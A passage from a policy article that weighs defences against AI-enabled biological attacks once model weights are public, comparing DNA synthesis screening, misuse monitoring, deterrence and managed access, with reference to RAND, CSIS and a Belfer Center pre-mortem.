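| Group | Effect once weights are public | Most useful against |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to dangerous information and AI tools (three measures) | Weak for the published model, unless it never learned the dangerous material; still useful for newer models and sensitive data | Lone attackers |
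| Screening sales of biological materials (one) | Unchanged | Lone attackers and small groups |
| Detecting misuse by monitoring the use of AI models and sharing warning signs (two) | Monitoring misses models on private computers; other warning signs remain | Anyone who leaves traces with several organisations |
| Deterring attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response (three) | Unchanged | Well-funded groups and states; rapid response limits the harm from any attacker |

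Screening is the clearest example of a defence that open weights don't weaken. Companies that make DNA and RNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms, and check who is buying. These checks work the same way whether the customer got advice from a hosted model, an uncensored copy of Kimi or a textbook. RAND wants product and customer screening to cover more of the biological materials an attacker could use.

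In the formula for added harm, screening lowers the chance of success both without a model (P₀) and with one (P₁). If screening stops 80% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the gap between P₀ and P₁ also shrinks by 80%, and the 30,000 deaths calculated above become 6,000. Better refusals on a hosted model would leave the 30,000 almost unchanged if the attacker could use an equally good open model.

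Real screening may fall well short of 80%. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists won't be enough if people can easily design new organisms, which match nothing on a list. It describes this ability as well beyond today's most advanced AI systems, though it may be closer than it seems. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) includes among its priorities checks on metadata and audit logs before DNA synthesis, which might catch a suspicious design that a list would miss. Screening also does little against a state that can make its own DNA.

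Guerra says that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't slow down a sophisticated state with a weapons programme, whereas early detection and attribution might. This is plausible for a government that fears retaliation, but less convincing for a cult like Aum Shinrikyo or for someone who expects to die in the attack. Rapid response reduces the number of deaths even if the attacker doesn't care about being caught.

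Open weights weaken monitoring most, because warning signs then have to come from other sources, such as suppliers, laboratories and police. RAND wants systems that can combine signs that look harmless alone. No single company or country could build these systems, and much of the information they need belongs to organisations that don't normally share it.

Managed access can still protect whatever nobody has published yet. Guerra told Axios that open biological tools and datasets worry her more than the proprietary ones that drug companies already guard. She would fund large projects to produce biological data for medicine, and let only legitimate scientists use the datasets that are easiest to misuse. Axios notes that this could slow research. The burden would probably fall hardest on scientists outside well-known institutions. In October she described the aim as managed access and "not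 blanket prohibitions". Amodei and the letter's signatories say they want something similar for models.

RAND cautions that some of the nine defences will take years to build and that several will work less well if the US acts alone. Governments will therefore have to choose what to build first, and that choice depends on how an attack is most likely to happen. In October 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues addressed this question in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. They examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, and make nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. Distributors got little attention in the July exchange, although sites like Hugging Face are among the few that can still make a dangerous model harder to find after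 its developer has published it.
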